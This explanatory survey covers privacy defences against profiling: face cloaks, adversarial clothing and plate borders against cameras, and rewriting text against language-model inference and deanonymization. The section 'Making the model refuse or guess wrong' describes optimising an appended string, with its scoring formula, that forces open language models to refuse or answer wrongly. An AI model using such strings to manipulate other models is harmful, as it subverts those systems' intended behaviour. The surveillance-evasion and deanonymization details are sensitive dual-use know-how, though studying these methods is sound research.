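A profiler that has never heard of cloaks can still remove their protection by accident when it upgrades its model for ordinary reasons. It needs the old photographs to do this, because vectors from two different feature extractors are not comparable. A profiler that had kept only the vectors would have to collect the photographs again, and by then the user might have taken them down or replaced them.

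Short-term protection is a more realistic goal. Suppose a teenager opens her first account, cloaks every picture and wants to stop a stranger from identifying her with a face search engine this month. Her cloak has to work only against the model the search engine uses now, and she can check by searching for herself. She could not run that check on a private or police system. Her protection would end when the search engine upgraded to a model that defeats the cloak, or when a friend posted an uncloaked photograph with her name on it.

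### Newer cloaks and current systems

Even short-term protection requires a tool that works against current systems, and the recent evidence on that is mixed. In *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three tools against Amazon and Face++: Fawkes at its middle setting; OPOM, which computes one cloak for all of a person's pictures; and AMT-GAN, which adds make-up to the face. AMT-GAN did best, but the services still reported a match for most pictures. Face++ also reported a match for most of the example pictures that Wang and colleagues took from four other papers.

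Wang and colleagues attribute this to updates the companies have made since the original tests. That is plausible, but they didn't test the tools on older versions of the services, and Cherepanova and colleagues had found in 2021 that Fawkes was weak against Amazon. Wang and colleagues also seem to have compared each altered picture with its own original. The two are easy to match because the pose and lighting are the same, so the results may understate how well the tools prevent a match with a new photograph.

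A newer cloak looks much stronger in laboratory tests. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) describes FaceCloak, which needs only one photograph of the user. It generates eight artificial pictures of her with different expressions, poses and lighting, then looks for one pattern of pixel changes that works on all of them. She can add this pattern to any later photograph with hardly any computation. On average across six recognition models and two collections of faces, FaceCloak prevented the closest match from being correct 81 to 88 per cent of the time, and kept the correct person out of the five closest matches 75 to 83 per cent of the time.

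Some of those averages include the surrogate, which is the easiest model to fool. The test also altered the probe but not the gallery, as if a stranger had uploaded the user's cloaked profile picture to find more photographs of her. The distance between two vectors is the same in both directions, so the test is still informative about the reverse case, for which Shan and colleagues designed Fawkes. But FaceCloak's code is public, so an adaptive profiler could train on its output.

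Using the same pattern on every picture may create a further weakness. A profiler with many such pictures of one person could in principle average them to estimate the pattern and then subtract it, much as a search engine can subtract random decoys. Fawkes instead computes a different cloak for each photograph, partly to make the cloaks harder to detect and remove.

*Flux-Guard* (2026) reports success against two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun, with faces altered by an image generator. It measured how strongly the services matched the altered face to a chosen other person, which doesn't establish that they stopped matching it to the original person. Wang and colleagues warn that a picture can closely resemble both people, in which case the user's real name could be the second result.

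Protection scores can also depend on how researchers prepare pictures for the recogniser. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) rescored existing protected pictures on three modern recognisers that no earlier tool had used as a surrogate. For MI-FGSM, a standard way to make such noise, the score on one recogniser was 31.1 under one procedure and 0.6 under another. On the other two, it fell from 58.9 to 5.9 and from 32.6 to 0.7. The procedures apparently differed in whether the software straightened the face first, as working systems do. A proposed remedy eliminated the drop on one recogniser and reduced it on the other two. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had avoided this problem by using already straightened faces, which they listed as a limitation that favoured the user.

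### Removing the noise

A profiler can also remove the added noise from the photographs instead of changing its recognition model. Most recent work on this concerns pictures protected against image generators, but the noise is similar to that used against facial recognition. The most popular tools for protecting pictures from generators are Glaze, which hides an artist's style, and Nightshade, which teaches a generator false associations. According to the University of Cambridge, people have downloaded the two tools almost nine million times in total.

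In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used these tools' public software to make their own protected pictures and trained a model on them, like the adaptive profiler in the face experiments. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that LightShed's model reconstructs only the added noise, not what the picture shows. If the reconstruction contains enough information, LightShed classifies the picture as protected and subtracts the noise. It detected 99.98 per cent of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones, and it also worked on Glaze.

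The protection can now be removed from a picture without training a model. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026), Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues gave protected pictures to ordinary image generators with instructions such as "Denoise this image". Many of these generators are diffusion models, which learn to restore a picture from random noise. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) describes how such a model cleans a protected face. The model adds noise in steps, then removes it along with the protective changes.

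Pleimling and colleagues' closest test to facial recognition used UnGANable, a tool that stops a certain kind of generator from reproducing a person's face. They kept only pictures on which UnGANable had worked, so none of the reproduced faces initially matched the real person. After they cleaned the pictures with Stable Diffusion 3, 77.8 per cent of the reproduced faces matched. Simple blurring raised the match rate to 63 per cent, which suggests that UnGANable was fragile to begin with.

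FLUX, a general image model, also removed protection better than software that other researchers had built for that purpose. A small test used 19 Van Gogh paintings protected by a tool called Mist. When a generator was trained on the protected paintings, a classifier included Van Gogh's style among its top three guesses for 1.3 per cent of the resulting images. That rose to 48.2 per cent when the specialised software cleaned the paintings before training, and to 74.6 per cent when FLUX did. Pleimling and colleagues tried to design noise that would survive their method, and failed. They also found that more capable generators usually removed more of the protection, so it should become less effective as generators improve.

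*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) presents a type of protective noise that resisted mild cleaning, such as compression, better than rival methods did. But none of the methods kept their protection under noisy upscaling, in which someone adds more noise to the picture and an image model then redraws it.

Websites and users may remove the noise by accident. In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) compressed protected portraits as JPEG files and then halved their width and height, roughly what may happen when someone shares a screenshot. One of the tools, DF-RAP, makes editing software produce bad results and is designed to withstand compression on social networks, but it lost much of its effect after both compression and shrinking. Edits of portraits protected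 by DF-RAP scored 0.51 before these changes and 0.88 afterwards, on a scale where 1 means identical to an edit of the unprotected picture.

In 2020, Shan and colleagues found that compression reduced Fawkes's protection but damaged recognition of everyone else even more. Wang and colleagues, however, later found that even light JPEG compression clearly weakened both Fawkes and OPOM on 100 pictures where the noise had a large effect beforehand.

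None of the six schemes that Pleimling and colleagues attacked was a cloak against facial recognition, and a generator that redraws a face may change the features a recogniser uses. But a profiler could store vectors for both the original and the cleaned picture and accept a match with either, though this would enlarge the gallery and produce some extra false matches.

### Changing the face instead

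Some designers no longer try to make the changes invisible. *AuraMask* (2026) uses decorative photo filters and takes one to three seconds per picture, whereas Fawkes and LowKey can take minutes. Wang and colleagues go further with PerceptFace, which replaces the user's face with a similar-looking one that recognition software should treat as a different person. PerceptFace requires the vector to move at least a minimum distance and then keeps the face as familiar as possible, whereas Fawkes limits the visible change and moves the vector as far as that limit allows.

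PerceptFace's developers expect friends to still recognise the user from her hair, clothes, build and company. Removing noise from the picture wouldn't restore her real face, because the software replaces the face instead of adding noise to it. But PerceptFace measures identity with one existing recognition model, ArcFace, and a later model might still detect traces of the original. The software also can't change the unaltered photographs that a profiler already has.

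## Printed patterns against surveillance cameras

Someone walking past a street camera can't edit the picture, but she can choose what to wear after the camera's operator has chosen a model. To benefit from choosing second, she needs to know which model the operator chose or find a pattern that fools many models.

### How a detector finds a person

Most of these patterns target object detectors, the software that finds people and vehicles in a picture. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a popular family of free detectors. A detector starts with many candidate boxes of different positions, sizes and shapes. For each one, it calculates where the edges should go and a confidence score for whether the box contains, say, a person. It discards every box that scores below a set threshold. Where several of the remaining boxes overlap heavily, it usually keeps only the one with the highest score and draws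 it on the screen with a label.

Suppose the threshold for reporting a person is 50 per cent. A woman on the pavement produces many overlapping boxes, and the highest score is 94 per cent. If her shirt lowers the score of the box around her whole body to 20 per cent, but a box around her head and shoulders still scores 60, the camera reports a person. The University of Maryland's *Invisibility cloak* (2019), a web page about research on such patterns, explains that having many boxes makes a detector much harder to fool than a classifier, which gives one label to the whole picture.

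### Searching for a pattern

A designer with a copy of the detector can compute a pattern much as Fawkes computes a cloak, except that the changes don't have to be invisible. She starts with random colours, pastes them digitally onto people in a set of photographs and runs the detector. Her software then changes the colours in small steps, each chosen to lower the detector's confidence scores, until they fall below the threshold or stop falling. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) trained patterns against single detectors and groups of detectors, and measured how well the patterns worked against other detectors.

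A pattern that works on a screen can still fail on cloth, which folds, or on a camera that sees it from far away. Designers therefore paste it into the photographs at varying sizes, angles and brightness, and often penalise fine detail, which printers reproduce badly. The software looks for the pattern with the lowest value of

average confidence over the altered photographs + weight × roughness

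where roughness is the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels, and the weight sets how much smoothness matters.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, used a version of this method to design a printed border that makes software misread a number plate. In digital tests, the software read about twice as many plates correctly when the researchers left out either precaution, the roughness penalty or the step that matched the border to the camera's perspective.

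### One camera, several tasks

A camera system may run several models on the same picture. One finds people, another compares faces with a gallery, a third reads number plates, and a fourth records a vehicle's make, colour and distinguishing marks. A shirt that hides its wearer from the person detector can still leave her face recognisable. Bill Swearingen, the designer of the patterned Toyota, discussed person detection and face recognition as different problems in Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. A driver who defeats the plate reader may still be traceable, because Flock's system can follow cars without plates, according to the title of Schneier on Security's *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (2026).

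One task sometimes depends on another. If a camera runs its plate reader only after it detects a vehicle, a pattern that hides the vehicle from the detector also keeps the plate from being read.

Live face recognition seems to need its own tests too. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, tested disguises in real life and compared the results with earlier computing research. They concluded that digitally crafted changes work well but do not capture the complexity of a live system.

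### Weckert's shirt

In September 2026, the journalist Jason Koebler tried out a shirt with blurry green and pink shapes on it, made by the German artist Simon Weckert. *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) describes how he stood in front of a camera that ran YOLO and showed its output on a large screen. The software drew a green box around him, labelled "PERSON". The box disappeared when he held up the shirt and came back when he pulled it away.

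This is good evidence that the pattern can work against that detector at that distance. But Koebler held the shirt in front of him and doesn't mention trying a plain one. Any large piece of cloth hides part of the body, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the pattern.

Weckert made the shirt in response to new police cameras outside Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station in Berlin. He worries that the cameras will detect homeless people lying on the ground and alert the police. The police have not disclosed which model the cameras run, so he used YOLO as a stand-in, since many cameras run some version of it. He told Koebler that he could not promise the shirt would work at Kottbusser Tor, and that he would release a new pattern for every new version of YOLO.

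The wearer can't easily find out whether the pattern works either. If she lay down in front of a camera there and nobody came, she would learn little, because the camera might have missed her without the pattern. In the talk *Resisting Surveillance AI*, Pranav A (2026) reports that replicas of German police and government systems were highly error-prone and that the real systems aren't audited enough.

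### Swearingen's Toyota

Swearingen's project, noRecognition, uses a reinforcement-learning program that creates a pattern, tests it on detection software and adjusts it if the software still recognises the object. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), he said that after about 31 million tests, the program had produced patterns that could defeat all 11 open-source algorithms he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock.

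The tests behind this claim were digital, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). Swearingen told the magazine that beating any one model was "a solved problem" for him, but that he was still looking for one pattern that worked on many models at once. The figure of 11 therefore does not mean that a single shirt beats all 11 models.

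The results also depend on which models were tested. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), an amateur radio blog's summary of the project's research, lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognisers. The standard versions of some, such as YOLO, can also detect cars, but none is a dedicated plate reader or Flock's own vehicle detector. One of the person detectors came from the firmware of a commercial surveillance camera. In simulations, a full-body garment hid people from it in 148 of 240 cases (61.7 per cent). The project also tests a plain black garment of the same size and subtracts its score, which shows how much of the effect comes from the pattern.

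In a physical test, Swearingen and Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. Early reports described a clear success. Bitdefender, a security company, wrote that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing.

Carscoops (2026) gave a less favourable account in September. Without the wrap, the camera detected a vehicle with more than 90 per cent confidence. Swearingen said that the camera saves a picture only at 75 per cent confidence or higher. It still detected the car with the bodywork wrapped, and at some points the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows. Carscoops explains that Flock's cameras also use details such as the wheels and the car's heat.

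The result shows that a wrapped car can get past a Flock camera, though the wrap blocks the view out of the side windows. It doesn't show that the pattern was responsible. Windows are an obvious feature of a car, so covering them might have been enough. Carscoops mentions no test with a plain wrap over the same areas, which is the control the project uses for clothing. A convincing test would also need many passes, because these cameras often make mistakes with ordinary cars. Tsui mentions that Roseville, California, found its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29 per cent of the time.

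Carscoops reports no response from Flock. Swearingen is therefore the only source for the 75 per cent threshold, and it is unclear whether Flock has changed its software since the test.

### Tests at different distances and in different light

In researchers' tests, such patterns have worked less reliably than the demonstrations suggest. VentureBeat's *Researchers fool person-detecting AI with an adversarial T-shirt* describes a shirt from Northeastern University and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab whose pattern accounts for changes in the wearer's pose. It fooled YOLOv2, an early version of the YOLO object detector, up to 79 per cent of the time in digital tests and 63 per cent in physical ones.

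A figure of 63 per cent offers little protection against a video camera. If the camera had a 63 per cent chance of missing the wearer in each frame, independently of the others, it would miss her in ten frames in a row only about 1 per cent of the time. Neighbouring frames are similar, so her real chances would be better than that, but a walk past a camera can last for hundreds of frames.

Another difficulty is that a single printed patch goes out of view when the wearer turns. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) covered whole garments with a repeating texture so that the camera would see some of it from any side. Most of Swearingen's patterns also repeat, partly for this reason.

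Many tests give little evidence of how well a pattern would work for other people. Tests of clothing rarely varied the wearer's height and weight or how the garment was worn, according to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks* (2020). *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), a review of this research, found that researchers sometimes made public claims that went well beyond what they had tested, which could endanger people who relied on those claims.

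Kalidasu and Ganapathy tested their number-plate border under an unusually wide range of conditions. They photographed one car from 5 to 50 feet away, up to 20 feet to either side, in four kinds of light, and used a drone for higher angles. They targeted fast-alpr, a free plate reader that finds the plate with a YOLO detector and then reads the characters with a separate model. They had full access to both models. AI coding assistants wrote all the software, and the attack cost less than $100, about half of it for printing.

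| Test of the border designed to prevent correct readings | Change in correct readings |
|---|---|
| Added digitally to photographs | −72.5% |
| Printed, all conditions | −49.2% |
| Printed, full sunlight | −60% |
| Printed, at night with a flash | +35% |

Even in full sunlight, the software still read four in ten of the plates it would have read correctly without the border. The viewing angle made little difference. A second border was designed to make the software report a particular false number, which differed from the real one by only two characters. It succeeded 13.8 per cent of the time.

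At night with a flash, the first border made the driver easier to track. Kalidasu and Ganapathy had designed it to make the detector draw a box around the plate and border together. The border seems to have helped the detector find the characters, which were then easy to read because the flash lit up the reflective plate so strongly. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think a reflective border would solve this, but they didn't test one.

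They didn't test infrared cameras either. This is a serious gap because Flock's cameras can record plates by infrared, according to *Flock Cameras Can Still Record License Plates Using Infrared* (Chemello, 2026). A pattern's printed colours may look quite different in infrared, or disappear.

The border also worked on a larger version of the same detector, though it lowered its confidence by 14.2 per cent instead of 20.5. Kalidasu and Ganapathy chose not to test the border on commercial readers, to avoid helping people attack those systems, and they don't claim that it would work on other cars or plates. They expect simple defences to help, such as compressing and then sharpening each picture before the software reads it.

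### Number plates and the law

The border goes behind the plate because of Texas law. According to Kalidasu and Ganapathy, section 504.945 of the Texas Transportation Code restricts coatings, coverings and attached stickers, decals, emblems and "other insignia" on a plate, and prohibits illuminated devices that make the plate harder to read. Carscoops mentions Benn Jordan's adversarial plate stickers as a less conspicuous alternative to wrapping a car, but they could be illegal in Texas.

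Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their border is legal because it lies entirely outside the license plate. They cite *United States v. Granado*, where the court held that a plate frame is not an "insignia". A frame can still break the law by hiding some of the plate's readable text, as courts ruled in *United States v. Trevino* and *State of Texas v. Johnson*, but the border hides none of it.

Their argument is plausible, but these cases concerned frames, and a court might rule differently on a border designed to make software misread the plate. Other jurisdictions have different rules, so drivers can't rely on the Texas ones outside the state. Texas could also change its law, and Kalidasu and Ganapathy present the apparent loophole partly as a warning to legislators and manufacturers.

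### What the camera keeps

If a camera records all the time, a pattern defeats only the live detector. The wearer is still in the footage, and the police can search it later with a newer model. A cloak on a published photograph has the same weakness. Weckert seems to expect old patterns to fail, since he plans to bring out a new one for each version of YOLO. A later search may not matter to a homeless man who wants to avoid a police visit tonight, but it matters much more to a protester who fears being identified next year.

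If a camera saves a picture only when it detects something, a single miss can protect someone permanently, because there is nothing to search later. Accounts of the Toyota test conflict on whether the camera saved a picture. Bitdefender wrote that it recorded the car, while Swearingen's explanation in Carscoops implies that it would not have saved a photograph. It is therefore unclear whether avoiding detection gives lasting protection from Flock.

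The operator can also train a detector on the patterns. Swearingen keeps his most effective ones off the internet to prevent this, but he can't keep a pattern secret once customers wear it in public. Each garment in his first collection has its own pattern, which should make it harder to train a detector on any one of them. However, detectors of altered photographs could recognise ones that weren't in their training data, and the same may be possible with patterned clothing.

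### Standing out

A pattern that hides someone from software can make them more obvious to people. List (2026), in *Wear Your Way Out Of AI Surveilance*, writes that Weckert "sticks out like the proverbial sore thumb" in his own design, and Carscoops makes a similar point about the Toyota. This matters less where nobody watches the screens, which is common because operators install detectors largely to handle more video than people can watch. At a demonstration with police officers on the street, the added visibility would outweigh the benefit of evading the software.

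A loud pattern can also help a different part of the same system by making a car or person easier to pick out. A silver Yaris looks like thousands of others, but one covered in coloured shapes is easy to describe and search for. Similarly, an operator who notices a garment with a unique pattern could use it to follow the wearer from camera to camera, even without seeing her face.

Being conspicuous is an advantage in protest. Weckert told Koebler that he also wants to teach people about surveillance and show them they can resist it. Buyers who want protection have less evidence to rely on. In June, Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) listed testing printed fabric on physical cameras as one of Swearingen's goals, and by the end of August his crowdfunding campaign had raised more than $130,000. Bruce Schneier worries in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial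 Recognition Systems* (2026) that such clothing is "mostly security theater", and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing.

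## False and rewritten text against language models

Someone who keeps her face off the internet may still reveal a good deal about herself in hundreds of comments about her commute, her rent and her children's school. Piecing those details together used to take a patient investigator. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do it in minutes for a few dollars. Researchers have responded with tools that change the text before she posts it.

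### What a model infers from ordinary text

Earlier profiling software mostly needed structured data, such as a list of page visits or film ratings. A language model needs only some text and an instruction to guess something about the writer, such as their job. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who wrote that turning 30 was fine and that they got more respect for driving people around. A model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver.

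Researchers usually test how well language models guess personal attributes on invented comments, because real comments with known facts about their writers are scarce and sensitive. SynthPAI, a widely used set, contains 7,823 comments by 300 artificial users, with labels for age, sex, income, education, occupation, relationship status, location and place of birth. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o guessed 71 per cent of these attributes correctly and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 68 per cent. On real Reddit comments that the researchers labelled by hand, the two models scored 79 and 73 per cent, though judging by the percentages, this set appears to have had only 70 answers to check. Both models are now well behind the best available.

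Questions to a chatbot also reveal a user's interests. According to *PromptPET* (2026), a profiler could assign each prompt an average of 1.93 labels from an advertising industry list, even after software had removed names and other direct identifiers.

### Linking two accounts

A profiler can also use a language model to identify accounts that belong to the same person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step system for this. First, a language model reads an account's posts and summarises what they reveal about the writer, such as jobs, places and interests. Next, the system turns each summary into a vector and retrieves the candidate accounts with the closest vectors. A model then compares this shortlist with the original account and picks the best match, or none. Finally, the system gives each match a confidence score,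 and the profiler ignores those below a chosen threshold.

A higher threshold raises precision (the share of named matches that are correct) but lowers recall (the share of findable people the attacker correctly names). Lermen and colleagues compared their system with an older method that other researchers developed to match Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

| Accounts to link | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision | Older method |
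|---|---|---|---|
| A LinkedIn profile and a Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| One Reddit user's posts in different film communities | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| One Reddit user's posts before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | about 33% | about 0% |

Most of the gain in the first test came from the comparison step. Without it, recall was 4.4 per cent. The film test was harder because the system was given only opinions on films, and half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90 per cent precision, recall was 3.1 per cent for users with one such film and 48.1 per cent for those with ten or more.

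In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent with web access descriptions of 338 Hacker News users. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user.

These people were easier to find than most. The Hacker News users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and the researchers removed the links and names afterwards. Two halves of one Reddit account are also more alike than a person's main account and a secret one. And in all three tests in the table, every account had a match among the candidates, which a real attacker can't count on. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the general case:

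precision = p × R ÷ (p × R + p × W + (1 − p) × F)

Here p is the share of accounts that have a match among the candidates, and R is recall. W is the share of accounts with a match for which the attacker names the wrong person, and F is the share of accounts without a match for which the attacker names anyone.

From this they estimate that an attacker could still reach 9 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. This seems too confident, because that precision requires F to be below about one in a million and they measured F on only 5,000 accounts. The estimate presumably comes from a threshold at which the system made no false matches in the test. But zero false matches in 5,000 accounts is compatible with a true rate of 6 in 10,000. At that rate, fewer than 2 in 100 of the named matches would be correct.

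Lermen and colleagues did not test whether false details in the posts would prevent them from being linked to the right account, but they plausibly could. A false job or city changes the summary and therefore its vector, which may keep the right account off the shortlist. False details might also affect the comparison step, since in the paper's illustration the model rejects one candidate for having the opposite opinion of an actor.

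### Removing the clues

Most defences so far remove true details instead of adding false ones. In each round of TRACE, a tool by Yan and colleagues, a language model acts as the profiler. It guesses an attribute of the writer and explains step by step which phrases led to the guess. TRACE also picks out the words that a smaller model, Llama 2, weighted most heavily. Another model then rewrites those phrases and words in more general terms, for example by changing "my husband" to "my partner". The rounds continue until the guess becomes uncertain, the text stops changing or five rounds have passed.

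With GPT-4o as the rewriter, TRACE cut GPT-4o's own accuracy on SynthPAI from 71 to 34 per cent and Gemini's from 68 to 35 per cent. On the real Reddit comments, accuracy fell to 30 per cent for GPT-4o and 33 per cent for Gemini. The protection therefore carries over to other models, because a removed clue is missing for every reader and a profiler can't recover it by paraphrasing the post. A better model may still infer more from the clues that remain.

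In a test with a version of Llama 2 as the profiler, rewriting the comments reduced accuracy on location from 74 to 7 per cent, but accuracy on gender only from 79 to 53 per cent. Random guessing would be right about gender roughly half the time, so the rewritten comments seem to have revealed very little about it, although Yan and colleagues treat this result as a limit of rewriting.

Using a strong model for the rewriting creates what *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) calls a privacy paradox. The best models run on companies' servers, so the user has to send the raw text to one company to hide it from others. A model on her own computer avoids this but will usually be weaker.

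### Making the model refuse or guess wrong

Yan and colleagues also tried crafted noise. Their second tool leaves the post as it is and adds a short string of characters that makes a language model decline to answer. The tool starts with a phrase written by hand, replaces parts of it at random and keeps a change if it raises this score:

score = log(chance that the reply starts with "I") + 5 × log(chance that the next word is "cannot" or "apologize")

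The tool makes up to 10,000 attempts at each of two stages, first for the opening word alone and then for both. Against Llama 3.1, this reduced correct guesses on another set of synthetic comments from 57 per cent to zero. Against a small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, it reduced them from 50 to 6 per cent. If the profiler guesses at random whenever the model refuses, the success rates rise to about 13 and 18 per cent respectively. Qwen2.5 tended to answer anyway, so the tool instead looked for a string that produced a particular wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman, and accuracy fell from 58 to 10 per cent.

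The strings don't carry over to other models as well as removing clues does. A string made for three Llama models together also stopped a newer model that the tool had not used, but that model was also a Llama. To make a string, the tool needs the probabilities that the target model assigns to each possible next word, and Yan and colleagues report results for strings only on open models, where anyone can read those probabilities. A user rarely knows which model a profiler runs, and a profiler who gets a refusal can try another model.

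Cleaning the text also weakens this defence. When GPT-4o first removed anything that looked out of place, Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from zero to 34 per cent. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, because accuracy was 57 per cent without any defence. But a profiler who is already paying for GPT-4o could ask it for the guess instead of Llama. As with a cloaked photograph, the profiler can also keep the post and try again with a later model that ignores the string.

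### Replacing true clues with false ones

A false clue could in principle protect better than a gap, because it can lead the profiler to a wrong answer. The most successful version in these tests isn't available to users. *Retrieval-Confused Generation is a Good Defender for Privacy Violation Attack* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a defence for the company that runs the language model. The company keeps a store of other people's comments in which a model has changed the personal details. When somebody asks the model to profile a set of comments, the system swaps each one for the least similar comment in the store, and the model profiles those instead. Across eight models, the average share of correct guesses on SynthPAI fell from 75 to 32 per cent.

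Peng and colleagues assume that the company can recognise a profiling request, which may be the hardest part. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about recognising such requests, because their attack consists of steps that look like ordinary summarising, searching and ranking. A profiler who runs an open model on their own computers also avoids the defence.

In tests by Peng and colleagues, adding false clues had no consistent advantage over removing real ones. They tested IncogniText, a tool that users could run themselves, which rewrites a post so that it points to a wrong attribute. On SynthPAI, it lowered the profiler's average accuracy only from 75 to 69 per cent, while an older tool that removes clues lowered it to 58. With one of the eight models, Gemma, the false clues made the profiler slightly more accurate. False clues worked better on a set of Chinese questions about urology,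 where the profiler tried to infer the patient's disease and the right advice. Accuracy there fell from 64 per cent to 32 with false clues and to 40 with clues removed. Perhaps changing one symptom can redirect a diagnosis, while a person's age or income shows in many small details.

Replacing names and numbers in chatbot prompts with realistic false ones may protect them slightly better than using visible placeholders such as "[NAME]". *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a program that makes these false substitutions. In a trial with 100 prompts, a language model that tried to recover the original details found none of those replaced with false ones and 1.53 per cent of those replaced with placeholders. Both methods worked well in that trial, so the difference matters little unless the user has many details to hide.

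### How well people do it themselves

Most people will not install any of these tools. In the summer of 2025, Wang and colleagues surveyed 240 US adults online to test what people can do unaided. Each participant read four short SynthPAI comments and rated how likely a language model was to infer each of the eight attributes. The researchers then revealed the one attribute a model had inferred and asked the participant to rewrite the comment to hide it without changing the meaning.

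Participants recognised the right attribute 48 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for guessing. They did best on location and relationship status and worst on occupation, which only 21 per cent noticed. Their rewrites stopped the inference in 28 per cent of cases, while ChatGPT's rewrites, made with the same information and a simple prompt, stopped it in 50 per cent. Rescriber is a program that looks for explicit personal information. In the comments where it found anything to change, it stopped the inference 24 per cent of the time when it used placeholders and 12 per cent when it used vaguer terms.

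The 28 per cent probably overstates how often writers would succeed outside a study, where nobody tells them which attribute is at risk. If they succeeded equally often with the clues they noticed and those they missed, they would notice and block only about one inference in eight.

Wang and colleagues also sorted 124 of the rewrites by strategy. Some used more than one.

| Strategy | Share of rewrites | Share that worked |
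|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Deleting the clue | 33% | 63% |
| Using a more general term | 19% | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

The success rates are too high because the researchers aimed for equal numbers of successes and failures when they chose the sample, so the ranking of strategies is more informative. Paraphrasing was the most popular strategy but the least effective, since it usually kept the clue in other words. Only about 12 rewrites used false details, too few to tell whether they work better or worse than deletion.

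### One post among eleven

In one of the study's examples, a comment mentioned the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of the Munich Residenz. ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace", and a model still placed the writer in Munich. An invented post shows how this happens and what a false clue would add:

"The Duke of Wellington had a new traffic cone on his head when I walked to work this morning."

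The writer lives in Glasgow, where people have been putting traffic cones on the Duke of Wellington's statue for decades. A program that removes names might change the post to "A statue had a new traffic cone on its head when I walked to work this morning." This would hardly help, because the cone is a better clue to the city than the Duke's name. "I saw something silly on my way to work" would hide the city but lose most of the joke. The writer could also move the scene to Edinburgh: "Greyfriars Bobby had a traffic cone on his head when I walked to work this morning." Anyone who read only that post would probably guess that the writer lives in Edinburgh.

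Suppose the profiler has ten more of her posts. Seven are about cooking and television. The other three complain about rents in Partick, describe a day trip to Edinburgh and mention an underground line that runs in a circle. Say the false post is 50 times as likely to come from someone in Edinburgh as from someone in Glasgow, and each of these three is ten times as likely to come from Glasgow. If the profiler had no prior reason to favour either city and the clues are independent, the odds are 10 × 10 × 10 ÷ 50, or 20 to 1 in favour of Glasgow. The false clue lowers the odds, which would have been 1,000 to 1 if she had left the statue out, but the profiler would still be 95 per cent sure that she lives in Glasgow.

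A second false clue of the same strength would shift the odds to 2.5 to 1 in favour of Edinburgh. If it pointed to Cardiff instead, the two false clues would support different cities, and Glasgow would remain much more likely than either. False clues therefore need to be consistent with each other over many posts. Even then, a profiler who suspects that she plants them can give them less weight.

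### A profiler who reads everything

Experiments support the example's main point, that changing one post does little when others contain the same fact. In *Reading Is Not Leaking*, Al Ameen (2026) gave each of 16 artificial people two separate true records of their number of children and two of their email provider. The profiling program still recovered all 32 facts after one record of each was deleted.

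Al Ameen also planted facts in the public records of artificial companies, each in only one place, and tested 188 of them against four language models. Rewording the sentence that contained a fact in vaguer but true terms hid essentially all of them. Adding harmless true sentences around the unchanged original hid nothing. One of the models, Gemma 4, recovered 114 of the facts before the additions and 119 after. Because the added sentences were true, the test covered diluting a record rather than falsifying it. But Al Ameen mentions earlier work on personal data in which contradictory additions also failed to overturn a well-supported inference.

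A person's writing style can identify them even if their posts contain no identifying facts. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, measured how this risk grows with the number of posts. They took two sets of posts from each of 250 Reddit users and had a program match each user's sets by style. With eight unaltered posts in each set, the right person was always among the program's top eight candidates.

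Rewriting each post separately helps at first, but small habits that survive in each one add up. Ma and colleagues therefore had a language model write several versions of every post and chose among them by looking at the whole set. For each post, the preferred version has the lowest value of

weight × similarity to the user's other set − (1 − weight) × similarity to the closest sets by other people

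so the two sets drift apart and each blends in with other people's writing. Ma and colleagues score the attacker by rank: 100 points if the right person comes first, 50 if second, 33 if third and so on, averaged over all users. With 16 posts per set, the attacker scored 93 against KiP, an earlier tool that rewrites posts one at a time, 55 against another such tool, JAMDEC, and 40 against the new method. With one post, a version of the new method had held the attacker to about 2.

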